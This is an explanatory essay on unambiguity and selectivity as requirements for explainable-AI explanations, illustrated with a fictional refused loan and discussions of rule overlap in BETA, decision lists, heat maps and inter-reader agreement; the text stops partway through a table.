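# Unambiguity and selectivity as requirements for explanations in explainable AI

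## What do unambiguity and selectivity ask of an explanation?

Researchers in explainable AI try to explain why an AI system produced a particular output, or how the system works in general. They have proposed dozens of properties that a good explanation should have, including unambiguity and selectivity. An explanation is unambiguous to the degree that it gives one definite reason and allows only one reading. It is selective to the degree that it gives only the few causes that matter to the question asked.

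Unambiguity and selectivity sound like common sense, but they can be hard to achieve. Someone whose bank turns her down for a loan wants a clear explanation that doesn't list forty factors. But an AI model's output usually depends on many things at once, so any short explanation leaves some of them out, and there is often more than one possible short explanation.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide whether to grant loans. The model takes in four facts about an applicant: income, debt ratio (the share of income spent on repaying debts), the number of late payments in the past two years, and the average age of the applicant's accounts. It outputs a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the applicant's chance of repaying. The bank lends to anyone who scores 0.60 or more. A typical applicant scores 0.80. Maria earns slightly more than the typical applicant, but her debt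 ratio is 45%, she has paid late three times, and her accounts are only two years old on average. She scores 0.40, so the bank refuses her the loan.

Maria is fictional, but the inputs are realistic. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) lists account age, debt ratio and late payments among the features in the models of the credit-scoring company FICO.

Under the bank's model, either of Maria's two big problems alone would have led to rejection. An applicant who is typical except for a 45% debt ratio scores 0.46, and one who is typical except for three late payments scores 0.52. An applicant with both problems scores 0.42, only slightly lower than with the debt ratio alone. Maria's young accounts and decent income make up the small remaining difference in her score.

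If the model is a black box, people cannot tell from its inner workings how it gets from input to output, so nobody at the bank can see this quirk. FICO chose logistic regression, a kind of weighted sum, partly because people can interpret it. Deep neural networks are not interpretable in this way. They often have millions of learned parameters, and Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018) point out in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* that nobody can work out in advance what all of them will do together. But Lipton argues that a huge linear model, an unwieldy list of rules or a very deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

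Somebody has to explain a black box afterwards, from the outside. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek, 2020) distinguishes local explanations, which give the rationale for one prediction, such as Maria's refusal, from global explanations, which give the rationale for the model as a whole. People can also apply a global explanation to a single case, with some loss of accuracy.

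*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 sources on how to evaluate explanations and distinguishes five types of explanation, including the four that matter most for the loan.

An explanation can take the form of rules. An analyst could feed the model thousands of applications and fit a simple set of rules to its outputs: refuse if the debt ratio is above 40% or there are two or more late payments; otherwise grant. Researchers call such a stand-in for the model a surrogate.

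Feature attribution gives each input a score for its influence on one output. For Maria, the scores might be −0.22 for the debt ratio, −0.16 for the late payments, −0.04 for the young accounts and +0.02 for her income.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the outcome. If Maria had had a typical debt ratio and no late payments, the model would have scored her at 0.78 and the bank would have lent to her.

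An explanation can also be plain text, such as "We refused your application because of your credit history." Dembinsky and colleagues count text as a separate form only when a system generates new content, so a template that puts feature scores into words is still feature attribution. Lipton describes a system in which one model acts and another learns to write explanations by imitating human ones. The generated explanations can be plausible but fail to describe what the first model did.

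### Fidelity, and the trouble with "completeness"

*Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018), a thesis on comparing explanation methods, remarks that it is very easy to write a clear, short explanation that has no connection with the model. Unambiguity and selectivity are therefore worth something only if the explanation has some fidelity, meaning that it agrees with what the model does. Ras and colleagues call fidelity arguably the most important property of an explanation. It is also the property researchers measure most. Of the 41 groups of metrics that Dembinsky and colleagues found, 18 target fidelity directly.

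Fidelity has two parts. Markus and colleagues, who take the split from earlier work by Kulesza and others, call an explanation sound if it is truthful to the model, and complete if it provides enough information to compute the output from the input. If the bank tells Maria that her debt ratio of 45% counted against her, the explanation is sound but far from complete, because it leaves out the late payments and everything else that went into the score. If the bank tells her that her postcode counted against her, the explanation is unsound, since the model never receives a postcode. The analyst's set of rules is complete, because anyone can use it to work out the decision for any applicant. It may still be unsound, which analysts can check by counting how often the rules and the model agree.

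Feature attribution has a completeness of its own, which is much narrower. It requires only that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output:

sum of the feature scores = model's output − baseline output

Maria's scores satisfy additive completeness. With the typical applicant as the baseline, they add up to −0.40 (−0.22 − 0.16 − 0.04 + 0.02), which is exactly the difference between her 0.40 and the baseline's 0.80. This property guarantees less than its name suggests. Her scores are Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all the combinations of other features. A high debt ratio lowers the score by 0.34 in someone with no late payments (from 0.80 to 0.46) but by only 0.10 in someone with three (from 0.52 to 0.42), and Maria's −0.22 for debt is the average. Without the debt problem, she would score 0.50 and the bank would still refuse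 her, but a reader who didn't know that the scores are averages might expect her to score 0.62 and get the loan. The scores add up correctly but leave out the most useful fact about her case, that she has to fix both her debt and her late payments.

Both meanings can appear in the same work. Markus and colleagues judge that feature attribution gives only a partial explanation and so fails completeness. In the same discussion, they report that other researchers call the adding-up property "completeness", and they treat tests of that property as tests of soundness. They also note that Gilpin and others use "completeness" for the whole of fidelity.

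Other papers use "completeness" in still more ways. In *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019), a checklist for describing explanation methods, completeness is how well an explanation generalizes, that is, how much of the model it covers. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) treats completeness as separate from fidelity, so leaving out secondary factors reduces completeness but not fidelity, as long as what remains is true. *Position* (2026), a paper on the weak foundations of explainability research, reports two formal versions. One is additive, and the other concerns whether a set of human-readable concepts is enough to recover the model's predictions.

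*Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (2026), a review of the properties that researchers in different disciplines demand of explainable AI, finds that properties often share a label while referring to different things: a feature of the explanation, a quality of the whole system, or an outcome for an institution. The review's own vocabulary table gives "completeness" as another name for sufficiency, which it defines as enough information to act on. It merges fidelity with soundness, and it lists "continuity" and "consistency" as two names for robustness, whereas Dembinsky and colleagues treat them as separate properties. The finding rests on a literature search and the reviewers' interpretation, and the review doesn't count how often labels clash. Still, the table is enough to show that two papers can both report on "completeness" and have no result in common. The table has no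 entry for unambiguity or selectivity.

People who agree on a term can still disagree about how to measure what it refers to. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, take three well-known measures of faithfulness (their word for fidelity in local explanations) and show that any two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Maria's case illustrates two of these measures. Sufficiency measures whether the features in the explanation are enough to support the output. If we keep her debt ratio and make everything else typical, the score is 0.46, close to her real 0.40, so an explanation that gives only the debt ratio does well. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output moves when those same features are removed. If we make the debt ratio typical and keep everything else, the score rises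 only to 0.50, so the same explanation does poorly. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a shared but incompletely specified idea, and that anyone who chooses a measure has to justify it by how it will be used.

### One definite reason

Unambiguity entered the explainable-AI literature largely under the name of clarity. Ras and colleagues surveyed work on explaining neural networks and drew up a list of properties that any explainer should have:

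- fidelity, the degree to which it agrees with the network's mapping from inputs to outputs;
- interpretability, the extent to which a user gains true insight into how outcomes come about, which they split into clarity (the explanation is unambiguous) and parsimony (the explanation is simple);
- generalizability, the range of network designs to which the method applies;
- explanatory power, roughly the number of different kinds of question it can answer.

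The last two items describe a method of explaining, so they don't apply to Maria's letter from the bank, but clarity and parsimony do. Ras and colleagues consider clarity extremely important in safety-critical applications, and they credit Lakkaraju and others (2017) with a way to quantify it for sets of rules. They give no fixed standard for parsimony, because how small an explanation should be depends partly on the user.

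Markus and colleagues keep the same split of interpretability but define clarity more exactly. They say a clear explanation "provides a single rationale that is similar for similar instances", which requires both a single rationale and consistency across similar cases. A bank could meet the first requirement and fail the second if Maria and her neighbor had nearly the same figures, but it blamed her debts and the neighbor's late payments. Each letter would give a single rationale, and they would notice the inconsistency only if they compared letters. Dembinsky and colleagues call this kind of stability continuity and class it as a technical property, separate from how people understand an explanation. That classification seems better, because an explanation can be definite and still change sharply from one applicant to the next.

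The demand for a single rationale is harder to meet than it looks, because explanations can be ambiguous in three largely unrelated ways.

An explanation may give several reasons for the same case. For example, the analyst's debt rule and late-payment rule each lead to Maria's refusal, and the rule set doesn't specify which one is the reason. Markus and colleagues generally consider global explanations clear, with overlapping rules as the exception.

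One explanation may also allow several readings. "Because of your credit history" could refer to the late payments or to the young accounts, and Maria would respond differently to each. Ras and colleagues consider this ambiguity inherent in pictures that highlight the important parts of an input, because even users of the same kind interpret them differently. Dembinsky and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a heat map highlights a strange part of an image and the viewer can't tell whether the model relied on the wrong thing or the explanation method failed.

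Several explanations may also fit the same decision equally well. A letter that cites only the debt ratio is true and enough to account for the refusal, and so is one that cites only the late payments. Each is definite and easy to read, and the ambiguity shows up only when somebody compares them. Such ambiguity is not rare in practice. Dembinsky and colleagues note that different algorithms may produce conflicting explanations for the same model and the same case.

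Distinguishing ambiguous readings from ambiguous reasons resolves an apparent disagreement. Ras and colleagues rate rules high on clarity because people can read them like a formal language, while Markus and colleagues warn that rules can be unclear because they overlap. Both are right, since one claim is about how a rule is read and the other is about which reasons the rules give for a decision. Fixing one kind of ambiguity can also hide another. Suppose the analyst orders the rules so that only the first one that applies counts. Maria now gets a single reason, her debt ratio. But the analyst could as easily have put the late-payment rule first, and then the same model and figures would have given her late payments as the reason.

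### The few causes that matter

Selectivity comes from the study of how people explain things to each other. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and reported that people rarely, if ever, expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes out of a possibly infinite number and treat those as the explanation. Miller separates this selection from causal attribution, which is finding out what the causes were, so an explainer who has found all the causes still has to choose which ones to give.

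His example is a system that classifies pictures of arthropods. In its table of features, spiders differ from beetles in the number of legs, the number of eyes, the type of eyes and the number of wings. When a user asks why the system labeled a picture as a spider instead of a beetle, it is enough to answer that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six, without mentioning the other three differences.

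The beetle in "instead of a beetle" is what Miller calls a foil, the alternative that the questioner has in mind. Changing the foil changes which causes matter. Maria's question is presumably why the bank refused her when it could have lent, and the debt ratio and the late payments answer it. Suppose her brother, a typical applicant except for the same 45% debt ratio, scored 0.46, and she asks why she did worse than he did. Although the model and her figures are the same, the answer is now the late payments and the young accounts, and no longer includes the debt ratio.

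Selectivity differs from parsimony because it requires an explanation to contain the right causes, whereas parsimony only requires it to be small. A letter that cites only Maria's young accounts is as short as possible but nearly useless, since older accounts would not have gotten her the loan. Markus and colleagues cite a competing definition from Montavon and others, who call an explanation selective if it gives relevance to the variables with the strongest impact on the prediction. This definition is close but does not include a foil.

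Miller's finding describes people, but he turns it into a requirement for machines by arguing that, in many applications, systems need to respect such findings to be truly explainable. This requirement is easy to accept for Maria, but harder for an auditor who wants to know whether the model relies on anything it shouldn't, because the minor causes may be what the auditor most needs to see. *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2019), which also uses a refused loan as its example, goes further than Miller and ranks selectiveness above truthfulness, arguing that selection may exclude some of the true reasons. That ranking is unnecessary if we distinguish soundness from completeness, because leaving out a true reason makes an explanation less complete but doesn't necessarily make anything in it false.

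Lipton's paper does not contain the idea of selectivity, although writers on explainable AI often cite it for that too. He identifies the goals behind the demand for interpretable models as trust, causality, transferability (whether the model will hold up in new conditions), informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions. The confusion may come partly from a shared surname, since the philosopher Peter Lipton wrote an influential paper on contrastive explanation in 1990.

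The ideas in Lipton closest to selectivity are simulatability and sparsity. A model is simulatable if a person can hold the whole of it in mind at once and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. This fits the common claim that sparse linear models, which give most features a weight of zero, are easier to interpret than dense ones. Both ideas call for a small model, but neither involves picking out the causes that matter to a question. Simulatability is almost the reverse of selection, since it requires that a person can take in the complete model. Lipton even criticizes terse answers in his one remark on them, imagining a doctoral student who asks an advisor where to send a paper and gets back only the name of a conference. The answer is not much help, because the student can't combine it with what she already knows. Lipton's work is more relevant to unambiguity. He writes that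 if people are to contest the decisions of algorithms, explanations seem to need clear reasoning based on falsifiable propositions.

### Each without the other

An explanation can meet either requirement and fail the other. "Because of your credit history" is at least meant to be selective, since it leaves out Maria's income and debts and points to one area, but she can't tell what in that area went wrong. The analyst's two overlapping rules are also selective. They contain exactly the two causes that mattered, but leave open which one was the reason.

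For the opposite case, suppose the bank replaces the rules with a large decision tree, in which each applicant follows exactly one path from the top to a decision. Maria's path has forty conditions. It checks her debt ratio six times against increasingly fine limits and confirms that her income is between two figures. The explanation is unambiguous, because every condition is precise and no other path applies to her, but she has to search through the conditions to find the answer to her question.

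The two requirements aren't quite independent, so a designer can't simply work on one and then the other. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) observes that without the complete causal chain, several explanations are typically possible for one event, each pointing to different causes. The complete account of Maria's refusal, with every score for every combination of her four facts, allows only one explanation. Once the bank cuts it down to one cause, it can choose between two equally good letters, and Maria will see only the one it sends.

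## How is unambiguity measured when the explanation is a set of rules?

One kind of ambiguity is easy to count when the explanation is a set of rules. Each rule either fits a case or doesn't, so an analyst can go through a bank's past applicants, for example, and count how many rules fit each one. The explanation gives an applicant one definite reason if exactly one rule fits, two reasons if two fit, and no reason if none fits.

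*Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) used such a count to train models that consist entirely of rules. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) applied it to explanations of black boxes, in a method called BETA (Black Box Explanations through Transparent Approximations). Ras and colleagues had this work in mind when they wrote that clarity can be quantified. *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) described essentially the same method at greater length, renamed it MUSE, and gave several details that change how one should read the results.

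### How BETA builds an explanation

BETA needs only a dataset and the model's label for each case to produce a two-level decision set. A decision set is an unordered collection of if-then rules. In the two-level version, an outer condition defines a region of cases, or neighborhood, and inner rules describe what the model does there. For a bank, the outer condition might be "the applicant is under 30" and one inner rule "if the debt ratio is above 40%, refuse". Each complete rule has an outer condition q, an inner condition s and a label c, and a case fits the rule if it meets both q and s.

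A standard algorithm for finding frequent combinations collects a long list of candidate conditions for the rules, each of which holds for at least 1% of the cases. A user who cares about particular features, such as exercise and smoking in a medical model, can restrict the outer conditions to those features. The explanation then shows what the model predicts for each group, such as smokers who exercise and smokers who don't.

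BETA then has to choose among the candidates. In the BETA paper, Lakkaraju and colleagues define unambiguity as giving "a single, deterministic rationale" for the prediction in every case, and they turn it into two counts, with a third for fidelity. For a set of rules R, a dataset D and a black box B:

ruleoverlap(R) = Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ (number of cases in D that fit both rule i and rule j)

cover(R) = number of cases in D that fit at least one rule

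disagreement(R) = Σᵢ (number of cases x in D that fit rule i but for which B(x) ≠ cᵢ)

Good explanations have low overlap, high cover and low disagreement. BETA combines the three with two measures of simplicity into one score and looks for the set of rules that maximizes it:

λ₁(P − numpreds) + λ₂(O − featureoverlap) + λ₃(O′ − ruleoverlap) + λ₄ cover + λ₅(F − disagreement)

Here numpreds is the total number of single conditions across all rules, and featureoverlap counts how often the same feature appears in both an outer and an inner condition. P, O, O′ and F are upper bounds that keep every term from going negative. The weights λ₁ to λ₅ set how much each goal counts. The number of rules, the length of the longest condition and the number of neighborhoods also have hard limits, which Lakkaraju and colleagues set to 20, 7 and 5 in the 2019 experiments.

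Finding the best-scoring set is NP-hard, so BETA uses a local search that swaps and deletes rules as long as the score improves enough. The search is guaranteed to reach about a fifth of the best possible score. This guarantee is weak because the upper bounds are very large compared with the number of cases. Unless the weights are highly uneven, an empty set would already score far above a fifth of the maximum.

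The finished rules usually leave some cases uncovered and others covered by more than one rule. A default gives every uncovered case the label that the model most often gave to uncovered cases in the training data. When several rules fit a case, a tie-breaker picks the one that agrees with the model most often.

### A hundred loan applicants

Suppose the analyst at Maria's bank runs such a method on 100 past applicants and gets three rules:

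- Rule 1: if income is low, refuse (fits 30 applicants).
- Rule 2: if debt is high, refuse (fits 25).
- Rule 3: if income is adequate and the job is steady, approve (fits 55).

Ten applicants fit both rule 1 and rule 2, and eight fit both rule 2 and rule 3. Nobody fits both rule 1 and rule 3, since an income can't be both low and adequate.

| Rules that fit | Applicants | What the explanation gives them |
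|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 only | 20 | One reason to refuse |
| Rule 2 only | 7 | One reason to refuse |
| Rule 3 only | 47 | One reason to approve |
| Rules 1 and 2 | 10 | Two reasons to refuse |
| Rules 2 and 3 | 8 | A reason to refuse and a reason to approve |
| None | 8 | No reason |

Cover is 92, and 74 applicants get exactly one reason. The overlap is 18 if we count each pair of rules once. The formula above gives 36 because its double sum counts each pair twice, for example rule 1 with rule 2 and then rule 2 with rule 1. The doubling doesn't affect the search, because halving λ₃ would cancel it, but it matters when comparing figures between papers. Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2016 used another version, which divides by the number of cases and averages over the pairs of rules, giving an overlap of 6% for these three rules.

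The verbal description doesn't quite match the formula either. In 2019, Lakkaraju and colleagues described rule overlap as the number of rationales beyond one that the explanation gives for each case. A case that fits three rules has two additional rationales, but it belongs to three pairs of rules and adds six to the double sum, which counts each pair twice. The share of cases that fit more than one rule, 18% here, is probably the simplest figure to interpret.

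An optimizer can reduce overlap by removing information that a reader might want. If BETA deletes rule 2, overlap falls from 36 to zero, while cover falls only from 92 to 85. With equal weights on those two terms, the gain of 36 points outweighs the loss of 7, and deleting a rule can never increase disagreement or the number of conditions. BETA therefore deletes rule 2, and readers don't learn from the explanation that the model uses debt.

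Lakkaraju and colleagues saw a similar effect in their 2016 experiments, when they removed parts of their objective one at a time. On a dataset of about 150,000 patients with six diseases, their full method had an overlap of 9%. Without the term that rewards having a rule for every disease, overlap dropped to 1%, but the rules no longer mentioned myelofibrosis, a rare blood cancer. BETA has no such term. When they instead removed the terms that favor few and short rules, overlap fell to 4%, but the average rule grew from about three conditions to about seven. An explanation can therefore reduce overlap by leaving things out or by using longer rules, and readers can't tell which from the overlap figure alone.

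### Rules that agree and rules that contradict each other

The ten applicants with low income and high debt match two rules that both predict refusal. The eight with high debt, adequate income and a steady job match one rule that predicts refusal and another that predicts approval. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, call the first kind of overlap positive and the second kind negative.

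BETA's overlap count adds the two together. This was a step back from the 2016 objective, which had a separate term for each so that users could weight them differently. The disagreement count restores some of the difference. Whatever the model predicts for one of the eight applicants, either rule 2 or rule 3 is wrong, so each of these applicants adds one to disagreement as well as two to overlap.

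Tie-breaking doesn't remove the contradiction for a reader. Suppose rule 3 agrees with the model more often than rule 2 does. BETA then assigns "approve" to all eight, but rule 2 is still printed as "if debt is high, refuse". Yang and van Leeuwen (2024), in *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets*, point out that such a ranking puts a hidden order on a supposedly unordered set. Rule 2 now means "if debt is high, refuse, unless a higher-ranked rule also fits", but the printed rules don't show which rules rank higher. Yang and van Leeuwen consider this harder to trace than an explicit order, where the reader at least knows which rule comes first.

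Siala and colleagues tested how common negative overlap is in rules from widely used software. For every pair of rules with different predictions, they used a logic solver to check whether any possible case could fit both. On average, about 50% of such pairs overlapped in rule sets from Orange, a data-mining toolkit, and 99% in those from Boomer, a library that learns large collections of rules. Boomer's result is expected because it uses boosting, which combines many overlapping rules to improve accuracy, and no single rule is meant to be the reason for a prediction.

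Siala and colleagues' results for Anchors are more worrying, because Anchors is designed to explain predictions. It explains each prediction with a rule that is meant to be sufficient for it. They generated anchors for three datasets and four kinds of model and found contradictions in all twelve combinations, among 0.25% to 9.4% of the pairs with different predictions. So two people could each get a seemingly definite rule, while a third person could fit both rules and not know which prediction to expect.

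These percentages can't be compared directly with BETA's, because they are based on pairs of rules, whereas BETA counts cases. In the loan example, two pairs of rules have different predictions (1 with 3, and 2 with 3), and the rules in one of those pairs overlap. The overlap rate is therefore 50%, the same as the Orange average, even though the contradiction affects only 8 applicants in 100.

Counting pairs has the clear advantage of not depending on which cases are in the data. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, object that the 2016 measure of overlap is calculated only from cases in the dataset, and BETA's has the same limitation. For example, a lender might have the rules "low income, refuse" and "owns a house outright, approve". If none of the 100 applicants in the data had a low income and owned a house outright, the measured overlap is zero, even though both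 rules would apply to a later applicant who did. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev add that rules with this kind of conflict don't define a classifier, and that they know of no rigorous method for learning decision sets that guarantees both no overlap and a prediction for every possible case.

Decision trees have both properties, since every case follows exactly one path, but their paths tend to be long. Siala and colleagues analyzed 196 classification trees from the scikit-learn library. In 175 of them, they found redundant conditions, which one could delete from a path without changing any prediction because other paths with the same prediction already covered the cases that the deletion would let in. On average, a third of the conditions in those trees were redundant. They also prove that if a set of rules has neither negative overlap nor redundant conditions, a reader can take any rule that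 fits a case as a sufficient reason for the prediction, with no further computation.

That result can hold even when overlap is positive, so overlap may not be a defect. Yang and van Leeuwen think that rules may overlap as long as they roughly agree. Their rules give probabilities instead of verdicts. In one example, one rule gives a winter flight in snow a 72% chance of delay, and another gives an evening flight from a large hub a 35% chance. For a flight that matches both rules, their model estimates the chance from all flights that match either one, so neither rule takes priority. They prove that the model fits worse when overlapping rules have very different probabilities, which pushes the learning method toward rules that agree where they overlap. When the rules roughly agree, each rule that matches a flight is an approximately faithful explanation by itself.

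Maria's case supports this view. The two overlapping rules show her that she has to fix both her debts and her late payments. A method that minimizes all overlap would hide this by removing one of the rules or narrowing it until it no longer fit her. Strictly speaking, two rules still give her two reasons instead of one. But unlike the agreement between rules 1 and 2, the contradiction between rules 2 and 3 leaves a reader unable to tell what the model does. It seems better to count the two kinds of overlap separately and to treat only negative overlap as a plain fault.

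### BETA on patient records

In 2017, Lakkaraju and colleagues tested BETA on the records of about 33,000 people, whom a five-layer neural network had classified as depressed or healthy. Its rules had an overlap of 1% to 2% and a cover of 95% to 98%. The 2016 decision sets, trained to imitate the same network, did equally well on both measures.

The overlap was low partly because Lakkaraju and colleagues tuned the weights to keep it low. They started each weight at 100 and lowered the weights until cover on a validation sample was about to fall below 95% or the share of cases with more than one rule was about to rise above 5%. The figures therefore show that BETA can meet these demands with at most 20 rules, but not that explanations of neural networks are unambiguous when low overlap isn't required.

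Fidelity was lower. With five neighborhoods, the rules agreed with the network on about 85% of patients. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around individual cases, needed about 20 neighborhoods to reach the same level. BETA also reached that level with about 10 conditions per rule, while its competitors needed at least 20, although the 2019 paper puts the agreement at 10 conditions nearer 80%. Even at 85%, the explanation gives about one patient in seven a different label from the network's. Nearly all of those patients still get a single, definite reason, but it explains a decision the network didn't make.

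### Perfect scores and confused readers

Low overlap and high cover matter only if they make explanations easier to understand, and decision lists are a natural way to test this. A decision list chains its rules with "else if", so each case gets the first rule that fits, and a final "else" catches the rest. By design, it has zero overlap and full cover. If these two measures fully captured unambiguity, no format could be less ambiguous than a decision list.

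In the BETA study, Lakkaraju and colleagues gave each of 33 people one kind of explanation of the depression network and asked them five questions. One was whether, according to the explanation, they could be absolutely sure that a 65-year-old woman was healthy and, if not, what else would have to be true of her. Another 11 people answered the same questions using BETA explanations whose outer conditions were the features in the question.

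| Explanation | People | Correct answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| BETA | part of the 33 | 94.5% | 160 seconds |
| Decision set (2016 method) | part of the 33 | 89.2% | 231 seconds |
| Decision list | part of the 33 | 83.7% | 369 seconds |
| BETA, tailored to the question | 11 | 98.3% | 78 seconds |

The format with the perfect score was the one that people read most slowly and least accurately.

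The study had only 33 participants, which limits what can be concluded from it. If the three groups were equal, each had 11 people who gave 55 answers, and the accuracy figures come to about 52 correct answers for BETA, 49 for the older decision sets and 46 for the decision list. BETA's lead of about three answers over the older decision sets could easily be luck. Its lead of about six over the decision list falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance even if we treat all the answers as independent, which they weren't, since each person gave five. The difference in time is more impressive, as participants took 2.3 times as long with the decision list as with BETA. But the published results include no measure of spread, and one or two slow readers can change an average over 11 people a lot. The tailored version looks best, but participants in that study didn't explore the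 explanations themselves, because the researchers picked the right one for each question in advance.

An earlier study also provides evidence against decision lists. In 2016, Lakkaraju and colleagues gave 47 students in a data-mining course either a decision set or a decision list for diagnosing diseases. Students with decision sets answered 97% of the true-or-false questions correctly, compared with 82% for those with lists, with standard errors of one and two percentage points. When the students described in their own words which patients get a given diagnosis, 81% of the descriptions based on decision sets were correct, compared with 17% of those based on lists.

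Students often read a rule in the middle of the list as if it stood alone, forgetting that it applies only to patients whom no earlier rule covers. The third rule in one list assigned diabetes to patients over 60 with a body-mass score above a certain level, but the earlier rules excluded smokers over 50 with a respiratory illness and everyone at risk of depression. By the tenth rule, a reader has nine sets of exceptions to keep in mind. A decision list gives each case one definite reason, but people read that reason in more than one way because the written rule omits these exceptions, and rule overlap doesn't measure this ambiguity.

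The type of question may have made lists look worse than they are. Most of the questions gave a few facts about a patient and asked what followed, and answering that from a list means checking every earlier rule for possible exceptions. Someone with a complete record, like a loan officer with Maria's file, can go down the list and stop at the first rule that fits, but neither study tested that. The lists also came from a different learning algorithm, so they differed from the decision sets in content as well as format. BETA did better than the 2016 decision sets although their overlap and cover were about the same, so that difference, if real, must come from something else, perhaps the two-level layout.

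Such questions also don't measure whether the rules describe the model accurately. The researchers marked an answer as correct if it followed from the explanation, even if the network behaved differently. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) showed in *How do I fool you?* that rules in this same two-level format can agree closely with a model and still mislead people about it.

A much larger recent experiment suggests that no explanation format is best for every task. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 340 people complete 27,600 trials with explanations in the form of decision trees, tables of weights or both. Like any decision tree, the trees had no overlap and full cover. They helped most with a model that sorted mushrooms, where the features combine in irregular ways, but weights helped more with a model that graded wine, where each feature pushes the result steadily up or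 down. People also predicted the model's output less accurately when they had to remember the tree than when they could look at it, which was not the case for weights. With every format, they found it harder to work out what change would alter the model's decision than to predict the decision itself.

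## Do different readers take the same explanation in the same way?

The students misread decision lists that, by the count of overlapping rules, gave one definite reason for every case. Analyzing the rules alone can't reveal this kind of ambiguity, because it arises only when people read them. Pictures, charts and texts have no equivalent of rule overlap to count. Ras and colleagues rated attribution methods below rules for clarity because people read pictures differently and because a method with low fidelity highlights the wrong parts of the input, which fills the picture with distracting marks. They based this judgment on a survey of methods rather than a test on readers, but later experiments have largely supported it for heat maps.

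### What a heat map leaves open

A heat map, also called a saliency map, colors the regions of an image by how much they influenced the model's output. Suppose a model classifies a chest X-ray as pneumonia and the heat map highlights the lower left lung. The doctor knows where to look, but not which property of the region mattered. It could have been the brightness, the texture or the edge of a rib. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a review of 68 user studies, describes this as knowing where the AI is attending but not what it does with the information. Heat maps are even less suited to showing properties of the whole image. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) notes that they can only highlight features that have a location, and may draw attention away from contrast or lighting.

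If the colors show only the size of the influence, the doctor also can't tell from them whether the highlighted region counted for or against pneumonia. The map also doesn't show what the model was comparing pneumonia with, which could be a healthy lung or another disease.

A chart of feature scores, like Maria's, fills some of these gaps. The label "debt ratio" names the property, and the minus sign in −0.22 gives the direction. But a reader also needs to know that the comparison is with a typical applicant and that the scores are averages.

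Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, give a mathematical account of one way that the comparison goes wrong. They study models such as CLIP, which match images with words. A user enters a word, and the heat map should highlight whatever in the image fits it. But if the image contains only a dog and the word is "cat", the map often highlights the dog. CLIP represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers, and many heat-map methods are at least roughly linear in that vector. The vector for "cat" is the sum of a part that points in the same direction as "dog" and a remainder, so:

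map for "cat" = cos θ × map for "dog" + map for the remainder

Here θ is the angle between the two vectors. Among the names of 1,000 image classes, the average cosine between two names was 0.59, and no pair had a cosine of zero. The map for an absent object therefore typically includes a more than half-strength copy of the map for the object that is present. Someone who sees only the map may be unable to tell which word it belongs to. Bilgiç and colleagues reduce the problem by removing from "cat" whatever it shares with a list of other words before they compute the map. The new map shows what fits "cat" but not those other words, so a reader needs to know what was on the list.

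The way a designer draws the scores also matters. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) examines how people perceive scores drawn as heat maps, contour lines or simple masks. In a heat map, the designer chooses the lowest and highest scores on the color scale, and scores beyond either limit get the same color as that limit. A low upper limit can make a moderately important region look as important as the most important one.

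Even a reader who knows what the colors mean may not know what to conclude from them. If a map looks odd, either the model or the explanation method could be at fault. Dembinsky and colleagues show that a plausible map is no safer to rely on, because a faulty method can produce a sensible-looking map of a faulty model. People who judge models by how plausible their maps look will therefore reject some good models and trust some bad ones.

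Experiments suggest that such misreadings are common. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) describes a test in which 50 people looked at heat maps for networks that classified captioned images. The networks relied far more on the image than on the caption, but participants correctly identified which mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were very confident in their wrong answers about as often as in their right ones. In the 2020 study, participants with heat maps correctly predicted a network's output for 60.7% of images, but for less than half of the images that the network got wrong.

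Müller's review found that heat maps sometimes help people perform a task, but quite often make no difference or even make performance worse. The choice of explanation method had surprisingly little influence on the results, so better algorithms alone may not solve the problem.

### Accuracy and agreement

These experiments measured whether readers were right, not whether they understood an explanation in the same way. A researcher can measure both by giving several people the same explanation and asking each to predict what the model will do with new or altered inputs. Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the model's behavior, and agreement is how often the readers' predictions match each other.

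Even people who guess will sometimes agree, so researchers correct for chance, often with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when one answer is much more common than the other. Two people who each say "refuse" at random 90% of the time will agree on about 82% of cases, but their expected kappa is 0.

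Suppose four people try to predict what the bank would do with altered versions of Maria's application. Two see her score of 0.40 and the chart of feature scores. Both assume that fixing a problem removes its negative score, so they expect her to score 0.62 with a typical debt ratio. The other two, Ann and Ben, see only the letter, which gives her credit history as the reason for the decision. Ann thinks this means the late payments and expects a loan whenever those are gone, while Ben thinks it means the young accounts and expects a loan whenever the accounts are older.

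| Change to Maria's application | Model's score | Bank's decision | Both chart readers | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical debt ratio | 0.50 | Refuse | Grant | Refuse | Refuse |
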